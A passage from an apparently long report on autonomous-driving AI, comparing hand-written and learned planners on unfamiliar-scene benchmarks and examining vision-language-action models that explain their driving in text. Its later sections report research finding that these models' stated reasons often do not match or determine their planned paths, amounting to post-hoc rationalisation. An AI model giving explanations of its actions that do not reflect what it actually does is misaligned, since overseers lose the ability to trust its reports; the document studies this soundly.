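Both companies changed their rules afterwards. Uber changed its software to keep objects' earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. NHTSA records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because they could try to pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. A defender of rules can say that the method is supposed to work this way, with each failure leading to a fix that closes one more gap.

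How well this works depends on how much each new rule covers. Allowing for pedestrians outside crosswalks deals with one kind of behaviour, whereas keeping an object's recorded positions when its label changes helps with any moving object the software struggles to classify, including kinds that do not exist yet. A rule about positions and speeds usually covers many more hazards than a rule about what things mean.

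The method is also slow when it depends on accidents. In the law firm's report it filed with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) described the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. Simulation can find some failures sooner if it correctly reproduces what happens to a person under a car.

New rules can also conflict with old ones. Cruise's pull-over routine and Waymo's instruction not to hold up school buses were both safety measures, and each contributed to behaviour the company later had to correct. With 50 rules there are 1,225 pairs that could conflict, before counting conflicts among three or more.

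RSS avoids this problem for following distances because each nearby vehicle sets an upper limit on how fast the car may accelerate, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small addition could bring the problem back. If a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

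Limits that only hold a car back can therefore work together, but they cannot determine when it must move. The motorists in Japan who turned round in front of the tsunami needed a reason to go. A rule that gave a car such a reason would have to override other rules, and when it should override them also depends on what is happening.

### Braking for things that do not matter

If rules made a car brake for every object that might be dangerous, it would often brake for nothing. Uber told the NTSB that it had added a one-second delay to braking in emergencies because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, its software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. It did not warn the operator during that second. After the delay, the braking it was allowed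 to use could no longer prevent the crash, so the software only planned to slow down gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed the car to brake more abruptly. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but was then testing at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it has more time to confirm a detection. The result might not hold at the speed of the Tempe crash.

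Needless hard braking is dangerous mainly because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a paper bag. A driver 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of 12 metres per second, about 27 mph. If the first car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the second driver can still brake at 8 and stop with room to spare.

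Of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode before the Tempe crash, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. Some may have followed unnecessary braking, but NTSB does not say how many, and people also run into cars that have stopped for good reasons.

Caution is therefore less disruptive when the car acts early. In Tempe, moderate braking nearly four seconds before impact would have been enough, and a false alarm at that point would have done little harm. By the time the software had repeatedly failed to predict the woman's path, the only options left were braking very hard or hitting her.

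When a hazard appears late, the car has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the object is something the car must not hit, *H* the cost of hitting it, and *K* the cost of braking needlessly. Braking is the better choice when

*pH > (1 − p)K*.

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object ahead is a person exceeds about 0.1%. A check that cannot distinguish a bag from a child would have to stop the car for almost anything in the lane. Reliable recognition can bring the probability below 0.1% for a bag or a tumbleweed, which lets the car drive on. But a mistaken label can do the same for a person. A car that uses recognition to cancel its braking therefore has to be right far more often when it labels an object harmless than a car that uses recognition only to add caution.

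## How learned and hand-written drivers fare in unfamiliar scenes

Several things went wrong at once in each of the Austin, Tempe and San Francisco cases, so it is hard to tell what a better driver would have needed. In a simulator, researchers can change one thing in a scene, keep the rest the same, and compare how different driving programs respond.

### Why imitation can teach the wrong rule

Imitation training adjusts an end-to-end model until its paths match those of recorded drivers, but a match does not show which rule the model has learned.

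Suppose every construction site in the recordings has both a warning sign and a blocked lane, and the driver always changes lanes. Two rules fit these recordings equally well:

- change lanes when there is a warning sign
- change lanes when something blocks the lane.

If a sign accompanies every blockage in the training data, training doesn't favor responding to the blockage over responding to the sign. The network may well learn to respond to the sign if it is easier to detect. This shortcut learning stays hidden until the car encounters a sign without a blockage, or a blockage without a sign.

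Training by reward can correct the mistake, but only if the training includes an unsigned blockage, where a car that follows the first rule will crash and lose reward. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that most reward training for end-to-end models still uses recorded situations. The training program scores the path the model proposes, but the model never has to continue driving after its own mistakes.

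Practice of that kind can make a large difference. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares further training on recordings with closed-loop training. A model called AutoVLA initially got safely through 59.5% of the target scenes. This fell to 22.7% after more training on recordings, but rose to 78.5% after two rounds of closed-loop training. Because the closed-loop training targeted those scenes, the improvement shows the value of practice but gives little indication of how the model would handle something new.

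### Matched scenes in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how models handle new scenes, using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One route in each pair contains an ordinary CARLA scene. The other has the same location and traffic but one deliberate change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car at an odd angle. There are 17 kinds of altered scene. Developers may not train on them, but may use models already trained on general text and images.

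The table gives each model's success rate, which is roughly the share of routes it finishes without a crash or traffic violation. The last column gives the drop as a percentage of the model's score in familiar scenes.

| Model | Input | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
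| Orion (uses a language model) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo (uses a language model) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned) | True state of the simulation | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written) | True state of the simulation | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

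All seven learned models did worse in the unfamiliar scenes, with an average relative drop of 22.8%. Orion already failed almost half the familiar routes, so its small drop does not show that it is robust.

Newer models succeed more often but still show a similar drop. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these results and adds several models. Of the added models, BridgeDrive did best in unfamiliar scenes. It succeeded on 95.0% of familiar routes and 75.0% of unfamiliar ones, a relative drop of 21.1%.

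Different training may narrow the gap. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model trained on situations that its own driving had led to, just before an expert would have had to take over. Its success rate in the unfamiliar scenes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. When vehicles blocked the whole road, a scene missing from its training, it slowed and stopped, while SimLingo often drove into them. The paper suggests that the model had learned to stop whenever something blocks its path. If so, a learned driver can acquire a general response without training on each case or knowing why the road is blocked.

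### What the hand-written planner's score shows

The 95.3% in the last row of the table is not strong evidence that hand-written rules cope better with the unexpected, because the scenes were new to the learned models but not to the people who wrote the planner's rules. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing planner, PDMLite, to solve the Fail2Drive scenes (hence the "F2D" in its name), so that they could check that each scene had a solution.

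The comparison with SimLingo is also uneven. According to Ling and colleagues, SimLingo and TransFuser++ both learned by imitating PDMLite. They imitated the original planner, but the table compares them with the extended version, PDMLite-F2D. PDMLite-F2D also receives the exact position of everything nearby, while SimLingo has only one camera.

The result shows that a program without human-like understanding can respond reliably if it has perfect information and its programmers have prepared it for the scene. It leaves open how the program would do in other scenes.

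In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran the same extended planner in new scenes of their own. In one set, a vending machine stuck out into the lane by varying amounts, and the planner hit it in every run even though there was always enough room to pass.

It did better in other sets, where the car could pass in some versions and had to stop or wait in others. Bulat and colleagues measured how often each driver made the right choice, counting clean passes and correct stops equally. A car that always stopped would score 0.5. The hand-written planner averaged 0.74 and the best learned model 0.60. These averages leave out the vending machine scenes, because the right choice there was always to pass.

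### interPlan, where nobody had updated the rules

An earlier test called interPlan is a better guide to how existing rules cope with new scenes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) started with nuPlan, a large collection of real driving recordings with its own simulator. They added obstacles, traffic and new destinations to make 80 scenes, including construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes. Nobody had adapted the planners to these scenes, but the planners received a list of the objects around them, so they did not have to detect anything.

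PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that had won the nuPlan competition, scored 92 out of 100 on common scenes but only 42 on unfamiliar ones. It still did better than the learned planners, which scored between 50 and 75 on common scenes and between 4 and 25 on unfamiliar ones.

Most of PDM-Closed's failures came from what its rules did not allow it to do. It follows the centre of its lane and cannot change lanes. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, it avoided every collision but never reached the lane it needed. It still scored 62 in those scenes, mostly for driving safely and smoothly. When it stopped behind crashed cars, it scored zero, because the test treats getting stuck behind an obstacle as complete failure. A low score can therefore mean that a planner was unsafe or merely unhelpful. The same ambiguity arises with a cautious car in Brooks's street.

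Hallgarten and colleagues also tried letting a language model choose a manoeuvre for PDM-Closed to carry out. The best version raised the score to 53, but it often switched between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck.

Since 2024, learned drivers have improved, and researchers have begun testing them on unfamiliar scenes with simulated camera and lidar data. Scores from interPlan and Fail2Drive are not comparable because the scenes and scoring differ. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses interPlan's scene editor to create another 80 rare but recoverable situations. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested two leading planners on real recordings of rare scenes. They found that 65% of one planner's paths and 51% of the other's added a danger that the human driver's path had avoided.

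A fair comparison between rules and learning today would need a hand-written planner whose programmers had finished work before anyone wrote the test scenes.

### Failing to see and failing to decide

A car that hits an obstacle may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and chosen the wrong action. Fail2Drive helps to separate the two because it tests PlanT 2.0, a learned model that receives the true positions of objects instead of detecting them in camera images. The model's success rate still fell by almost a third in unfamiliar scenes.

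PlanT's mistakes at construction sites fit the shortcut explanation closely. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0. When they put a single mailbox on the centre line, about where a cone would stand at a CARLA construction site, PlanT swerved widely to avoid it, even though the mailbox blocked nothing. PlanT had apparently learned to respond to small objects in that position rather than to whether its lane was clear.

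TransFuser++ made errors in both perception and planning. When vehicles blocked the entire road, it correctly detected one but still planned to drive on at full speed. It also failed to detect some unfamiliar obstacles that were clearly visible in the lidar data. It misjudged the angle of badly parked cars but sometimes got past them anyway, so perception errors did not always lead to bad decisions.

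The four strongest learned models were much better at recognising new reasons to brake than at producing new manoeuvres. A score combining success rate with driving quality fell by an average of 7% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, 34% when they had to steer round unfamiliar obstacles, and 54% in scenes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road.

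In the five most extreme scenes, a wall blocked the road. Four of the walls had a full-size photograph of a road on them. SimLingo planned a path along the road in one photograph and identified a vehicle in it, much as a Tesla had apparently mistaken a sheriff's stop sign on a billboard for a real one. But the four strongest models failed all five scenes, including the one with a plain brick wall, so the photographs cannot be the only explanation for the failures.

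*AutoAgent0* (2026) addresses the two kinds of failure separately. Without retraining the original driving model, it adds a second detection system, a rule-based check on each path, and a recovery planner for when the car gets into trouble. Better detection mainly helped with pedestrians and animals that the model had missed. The recovery planner helped most in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from preparation for the test, because the developers trained additional pedestrian and obstacle detectors for Fail2Drive.

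Bulat and colleagues distinguish between attempting a manoeuvre and completing it. In one test, a car 1.84 metres wide approaches a gap between two parked cars. The gap narrows from 3.64 metres to zero over successive versions. In the 12 runs where it was too narrow to pass safely, the learned model TFv6 always stopped, while BridgeDrive always hit the parked cars, even though BridgeDrive has the higher success rate in Fail2Drive.

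The standard driving score can hide this kind of mistake. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for violations, so a car can gain more from finishing than it loses from a collision. SimLingo also hit the parked cars in all 12 runs but averaged 52.2 points, while the hand-written planner stopped every time and averaged 37.8.

Even the learned models that reliably stopped at a blocked gap rarely waited for an opening in oncoming traffic before turning left.

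### Reading predictions inside a model

These tests observe only what a car does, but in their probing study, Jeon and colleagues also examined models' internal signals. They used a classifier to predict from these signals which of 64 squares around the car, each 12.5 metres across, another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If the classifier predicted this better from the internal signals than from the model's raw input, the network had made information about the vehicle's future position easier to extract.

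The imitation model detected danger only in the last second before a collision, but a car travelling at 30 mph needs nearly two seconds to stop, even when braking hard.

The researchers then altered the predictions. The classifier identifies a pattern of signals that corresponds to a vehicle being in a particular square in the future. Adding that pattern to the model's internal record of a vehicle makes the model process the scene as if the vehicle were heading there. In some cases they moved a vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and in others they corrected a mistaken prediction. They used a second classifier to read where the model planned to take its own car.

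A model trained by imitation changed its plan in 36 of 59 cases, one trained by reward did so in 37 of 58, and a third, which predicts the paths of many vehicles together, did so in 40 of 64. None of these models uses language. This test is close to the kind of intervention that would give stronger evidence of causal understanding.

This is reasonable evidence that the models have a limited grasp of cause and effect without words, because their plans depend partly on where they expect other vehicles to go. The evidence is limited because a square 12.5 metres across is wider than several lanes, and the changed "plan" is the classifier's reading, not a path the car drove. The models also drive worse on emptier roads, which suggests that they still rely on shortcuts.

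The predictions also cover only position. To handle interPlan's accident scenes well, a planner has to treat two crashed cars differently from two cars waiting in a queue, because the crashed cars will not drive away. A model could adjust its plan to every predicted position and still wrongly predict that the crashed cars were about to leave. The study did not test whether the models represent why a vehicle will move or stay.

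### Scenes that someone had to think of

Researchers scripted every scene in Fail2Drive and interPlan, so somebody had anticipated each one. The tests are still useful because a scene missing from a model's training is new to that model. But people tend to script scenes that are easy to build and have a right answer a computer can check. It would be much harder to score how a car responds when a delivery driver waves it onto the pavement.

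Scripted tests also cannot show how often a car will fail in traffic. Fail2Drive counts a wall with a picture of a road on it as much as a badly parked car, though drivers meet badly parked cars far more often. The drop may not be the same size in commercial systems. CARLA's standard scenes reuse a small set of objects and layouts, which makes shortcuts easy to learn, while a robotaxi company's recordings probably include many construction sites with missing signs or cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation.

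Once researchers publish a test, its scenes also stop being unfamiliar. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a supervising program that its developers extended to handle Fail2Drive's conditions. The program raised the driving score of a model called AutoMoT from 74.8 to 87.4. Scores also rose from 79.5 to 91.8 on routes the developers had held back, so the improvement extended beyond the routes they had worked on. These results don't show how the program would handle a kind of problem that Fail2Drive lacks.

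Test designers could reduce this problem by asking people who do not know how a system works to write new scenes and keep them secret until the test. Those scenes would still be limited to what the writers could imagine.

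## Models that reason in words before they steer

Language models have learned from descriptions of many strange scenes that no fleet car has filmed. Vision-language-action models are the most direct attempt to use that knowledge for driving. These models write text about a scene, which developers call a reasoning trace.

### The case for language

Yu and colleagues argue in their survey that reasoning should be the "cognitive core" of an automated car, coordinating perception, planning and control instead of being one more stage in the chain. They find problems with three older approaches. Hand-written logic needs more and more exceptions as situations get more complicated. Formal causal models can in principle separate causes from coincidences, but too many factors in traffic are unmeasured. Earlier hybrids of neural networks and symbolic logic required engineers to link the two by hand.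 A language model already has broad knowledge of everyday life, and Yu and colleagues expect it to help when rules conflict.

One common conflict is between a working traffic light and a person directing traffic at the same junction. AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 Waymo talk describe a scene in which the light has not changed but the person's instruction overrides it. A car could learn this from examples, but it would need many. If an officer, a traffic light, a sign, the lane markings and a stored map could each indicate "stop" or "go", there would be 32 combinations. A single order of authority, with the officer at the top and the map at the bottom, resolves all of them.

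A programmer could write that order in a few lines, though, so it is a weak reason to put a language model in a car. It is harder to recognise who has authority and what a gesture means, as with Brooks's delivery driver who waves a car onto the pavement. General knowledge could help, because someone in uniform waving beside two damaged cars and a line of flares is probably an officer.

Yu and colleagues accept that language models work in a fundamentally different way from human minds. The practical case for language therefore depends on the text being right and improving the steering, not on the car having human-like understanding.

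### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's model of the same name, which Liu and colleagues trained on dashcam videos. The model works in three steps.

The first step converts camera images into tokens, the numerical units that language models process. In the main experiments, the model received images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with two seconds of data on the car's motion. Some tests added a route instruction.

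Next, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason produces a short explanation, one token at a time. For the parked lorry, it might be "Wait for the oncoming car to pass, then go round the stopped lorry." The explanation contains a decision and its cause in the scene.

A separate action component then produces the trajectory. It does not write out coordinates as text. For each of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart, it outputs an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which measures how sharply the path bends. If the car's speed is *v*, the distance it covers in one step is

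*s = 0.1v + 0.005a*

and in that time its speed changes by *0.1a* and its heading by *κs* radians. At a steady 10 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 100 metres (*κ* = 0.01), the car moves one metre per step and turns by about 0.6 degrees. Describing the path this way rules out jumps that no car could make.

The action component generates controls by refining random numbers. During training, engineers mix the controls from a recorded drive with random noise, and the component learns to predict the difference between the two. On the road, it starts from pure noise and refines it in five steps, each time predicting the difference and moving a fifth of the way.

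It receives the model's internal signals for the images and the car's motion as well as for the explanation. It can therefore plan a sensible path even when the explanation is poor, but nothing in the design forces the path to follow the explanation.

### Where the explanations come from

A recording of a human driver shows what the driver did but not why, so NVIDIA had to add the reasons. Wang and colleagues found three common faults in earlier collections of explanations. Some explanations were vague, such as advice to be cautious, and others mentioned irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather. The most damaging fault was that annotators who had watched a whole clip sometimes cited a cause that appeared only after the driver had acted, which trains a model to explain its actions using information it could not have had at the time.

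NVIDIA's procedure splits each recording at a moment usually about half a second before the driver's behaviour changes. Annotators first watch the two seconds before that moment and list only things that could have influenced the driver, such as the lorry and the oncoming car. They then watch the next six seconds and record what the driver did, choosing at most one of seven speed decisions, such as yielding, and at most one of eight steering decisions, such as changing lane. Finally, they write an explanation linking the decision to its causes.

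The full collection has 700,000 video segments. Wang and colleagues think people need to label or check about 10% of such data, and they used models such as GPT-5 to label the rest. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 and rated the causal links more than twice as highly as those in free-form explanations. A model that grades labels it helped produce could miss its own mistakes, although GPT-5's grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

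Even a careful label is a guess about why the driver acted. The driver may have slowed for the oncoming car, or may always slow near lorries, and the video doesn't show which. A model can therefore learn to give plausible explanations of good driving that played no part in producing it. The fixed list of decisions also includes only those somebody anticipated, and it has no entry for reversing out of a blocked street.

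### Rewarding the explanation and the driving

Imitating the labels left two problems. The text sometimes mentioned things that were not in the scene, and the path sometimes contradicted the text. NVIDIA then added reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several attempts, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward exceeds the group's average, *r̄*, and less likely if it falls short:

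*Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄*.

The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model gives the explanation up to five points for agreeing with the labelled one. A simple program gives one point if the speed and steering described in the text match the path. The third part favours paths that stay close to the human driver's, avoid collisions and keep the car moving smoothly. Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time.

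| Training | Explanation score (out of 5) | Text matches path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Explanation rewarded | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Matching rewarded too | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Safe path rewarded too | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation raised its score by almost half, but the explanation then matched the car's path less often than before. A fluent explanation with a high score is therefore poor evidence of how the car will drive. Rewarding the match between explanation and path helped a great deal, but about one output in six still failed a check that training had directly rewarded. Rewarding safe paths, which does not involve language, reduced close encounters the most.

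### What NVIDIA gained

In open-loop tests on difficult scenes, the explanations reduced the average path error over six seconds from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which NVIDIA reports as a 12% improvement. These errors are for the best of six paths the model proposed, but a car can follow only one. Another version named simple manoeuvres such as "steer left" without giving reasons, and its error was 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement came without stated reasons. In ordinary scenes, the improvement was about 5%.

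The simulator results are less clear. NVIDIA ran the model through 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The first version of the paper reports that the car left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for a model without explanations, and had close encounters in 3%, compared with 4%. The abstract of the January 2026 revision says the 35% reduction was in close encounters instead, and *Training Cars to Reason*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also gives 17% and 11% as the close-encounter rates. Either way, the difference is about 13 scenes against 8.

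The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault barely changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. That measure excludes cases where another vehicle came too close from behind. If the revised figures are right, much of the improvement was probably in those cases. Other vehicles in this simulator follow recorded paths and cannot brake for the car, so some of these encounters might not have happened in real traffic.

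NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without a human intervening, but the paper gives no distance. Independent tests matter because NVIDIA sells the chips that run such models. Others can run these tests because the company publishes the trained Alpamayo models under an open licence, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*.

### Too slow, and too vague about space

Waymo also uses language models, but not to steer. In one example the company gives, a police officer is using hand signals at a collision site, and the car has to interpret them in the context of the scene. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini supplies what Waymo calls "hints". Waymo says such models are "too slow for real-time control" and do not have enough spatial awareness on their own.

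The delay is more serious when the model produces more text. Alpamayo R1 takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, including 70 milliseconds to write a 40-token explanation. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 1.4 metres while the model writes the explanation, which is short compared with a stopping distance. If the explanation were ten times as long, the car would travel 14 metres. NVIDIA measured these times on a powerful graphics card, and a larger model or a weaker computer would be slower. Waymo's objection and NVIDIA's result can therefore both be right, for models of different sizes writing different amounts of text.

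Shortening the text does less to resolve the spatial objection. "Pass between the parked cars" is the same sentence whether the gap is 30 centimetres too wide or too narrow. Alpamayo addresses this by feeding image signals directly to its action component, so the path can depend less on the words.

Waymo's solution, as it explained in 2025, is to run two components side by side. The fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data, and the slower one interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A hint from the slower component about a burning vehicle can therefore change the route without delaying an emergency stop. But a hint that arrives late is useless in an emergency, and Waymo doesn't report in either of its accounts how often the hints help or mislead the car.

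Language can also contribute during training. Waymo trains models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their outputs, a process called distillation. If a large model has learned from text how officers direct traffic, some of that knowledge may carry over to a smaller model that produces no text while driving.

The Chinese company Xiaomi took another approach with its OneVL model. According to Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, OneVL computes its path from internal signals produced before any text. An extra component then turns those signals into an explanation for people to read, so generating the text does not delay the path.

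Other companies are more confident that one system can do everything. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say their end-to-end systems can reason like humans. That is a much stronger claim than that text improves a planned path, and tests of the path alone could not establish it.

### A test on rare scenes from German roads

Wagner and colleagues, mostly university researchers, provide a more independent test. They spent two years filming around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. Their collection, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes, each filmed with six cameras. It includes road closures, accidents, construction zones, snow, heavy rain, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each scene comes with an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right". In many scenes, the researchers deliberately chose an instruction that the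 car could not carry out because something was in the way.

Each model plans the last five seconds. The researchers compare the plan with three reference paths per scene, rather than just measuring its distance from the human driver's path, because more than one path may be acceptable. They give each plan a multi-maneuver score from 0 to 10. A plan like the expert's earns 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed earns 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction earns 4. Leaving the road without crashing earns 1, and crashing 0. Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points.

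A partial match scores in proportion to its similarity. For example, a plan that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed path scores 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 before any deduction for comfort.

This is still an open-loop test, so Wagner and colleagues compared their score with one model's closed-loop results in the CARLA simulator. The correlation was 0.59. The usual distance measure had a weaker correlation of −0.45 (negative because larger errors are worse). But even the new score accounts for only about a third of the variation in closed-loop results.

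The last column of the table gives the share of scenes in which a model's path matched every action stated in its text.

| Model | Type | Average score | Path matches text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 5.06 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving, with reasoning | 4.69 | 16% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics | 4.40 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | 33% |
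| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | 39% |
| OneVL | Driving, with reasoning | 3.91 | 39% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics | 3.65 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 | 30% |
| DMAD | Conventional end-to-end | 3.52 | n/a |
| UniAD | Conventional end-to-end | 3.29 | n/a |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 3.13 | 29% |
| Epona | Driving world model | 2.74 | n/a |
| Molmo2-ER | Robotics | 2.15 | 3% |

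Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Three of the four driving models with reasoning beat DMAD, the best conventional model. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored below both DMAD and UniAD, so producing text does not by itself guarantee a higher score.

No model did well. Both Alpamayo models, OneVL, DMAD and UniAD had a median score of 3.5, the score given to a plan that resembles none of the references. The Alpamayo models had higher averages because they produced more good plans.

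### Whether reasoning explains the difference

The models in the table also differ in training data and size. Researchers usually train conventional models such as UniAD on nuScenes, a public collection of about five and a half hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. Alpamayo R1 was trained on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. Speeds in nuScenes reach about 60 km/h, but the German test includes much faster driving. DMAD's plans averaged 10 metres from the expert's path, compared with about 3 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. DMAD's large error may come as much from unfamiliar speeds or cameras as from a failure to interpret a rare event.

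NVIDIA's own experiments suggest how much model size and data could matter. Enlarging the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reduced path error by 11%, and using 20 times as many video segments reduced it by 14%. Each reduction was about as large as the one from adding explanations in difficult scenes.

The general-purpose models are better evidence that broad knowledge helps. They had no special training in planning paths, and they received a single front image, the car's recent path and the instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash still beat DMAD. But they may have benefited more from what they learned before the test than from anything they wrote during it.

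The test scenes also limit what the scores can show about language. Night, snow and fast overtaking are rare in most driving data, but they seldom require a car to work out who has authority or why someone is waving. Scenes like the one with the officer at the red light would test Yu and colleagues' argument more fairly.

### When the words and the path disagree

To compare explanations with planned driving, Wagner and colleagues assign each explanation one of five speed actions, such as "decelerate slightly", and one of five steering actions. They do this separately for the first three seconds and the last two, which gives four stated actions per scene. A second program derives the four corresponding actions from the planned path.

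Even Cosmos-Reason2, the most consistent model, departed from at least one of its stated actions in half the scenes. The mismatch persisted when the general-purpose models wrote in Spanish or Chinese.

Matching all four actions is a strict test. Alpamayo 2's path matched 56% of its individual actions, and if those matches were independent, all four would match only about 10% of the time. Part of the mismatch could also come from the format, because the model's short explanations may leave some of the four actions unstated. This does not apply to the general-purpose models, which were instructed to state all four.

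Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the models' stated actions were better than their paths. They used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the stated actions into a new path, and scored it. For eight of the ten models, the new path scored higher on average than the original. AutoVLA's score rose from 3.13 to 3.90 and OneVL's from 3.91 to 4.42. The researchers suggest building cars in which language sets the action and conventional control software carries it out.

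The spatial objection would apply to such a design. When the researchers converted the correct actions from the expert's own driving into a path, it scored only 5.93 out of 10. Five speed actions and five steering actions are evidently too coarse to describe good driving, though a larger vocabulary would lose less detail.

By contrast, following the Alpamayo models' stated actions lowered their scores, from 4.69 to 4.30 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 4.69 for Alpamayo 2. The best planner in the test therefore drove better than it would have by following its stated actions, and an engineer who relied on its explanations to predict the car's next move would often be wrong. Both models also planned about as well when the researchers hid the text from the action component.

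## Whether the stated reasons determine the steering

Suppose a reasoning model comes up behind the parked lorry, writes that it will wait for the oncoming car, and plans a path in which it waits. The sentence may not have produced the path. Both come from the same camera images, and the sight of the oncoming car could lead to each separately. The words and the path would then agree in scene after scene, even though deleting the words would not change the path. Wagner and colleagues found something close to this in the Alpamayo models. When they hid the text from the models' action component, the plans stayed about as good.

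*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), calls this risk post-hoc rationalisation. The text looks like reasoning, but a separate planner or action component may have produced the path.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, training a model to write explanations might improve its internal representation of the scene, and therefore the paths it plans, even if those paths don't depend on the explanations.

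In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model outputs a sentence explaining that it will change lanes because the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. If the tree is the reason for the lane change, the car should drive straight on when an experimenter erases the tree from the images. That result would show that the path depends on the tree, but not whether it also depends on the sentence. To test that, the experimenter has to change the sentence and leave the images alone.

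Foutter and colleagues also compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. The later version's paths were often closer to the human driver's even where its explanation was no better or was worse, so better driving is poor evidence that the model's reasoning has improved.

### Training with and without reasons

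Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested the link between stated reasons and steering by leaving out parts of the training data. They built DriveMind, a collection of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recordings of real driving. Each sample contains camera images, an explanation, the path the human driver took, and a text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. They trained several versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different set of these components, and scored the versions' three-second plans on nuPlan's test scenes.

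| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion text and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and motion text | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Motion text only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning, and motion text without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, barely lowered the models' scores. Removing the text about the car's motion lowered them by 38 points in the open-loop test and 13 in the closed-loop test, and tripled the collision rate. The models had apparently learned to continue whatever the car was already doing.

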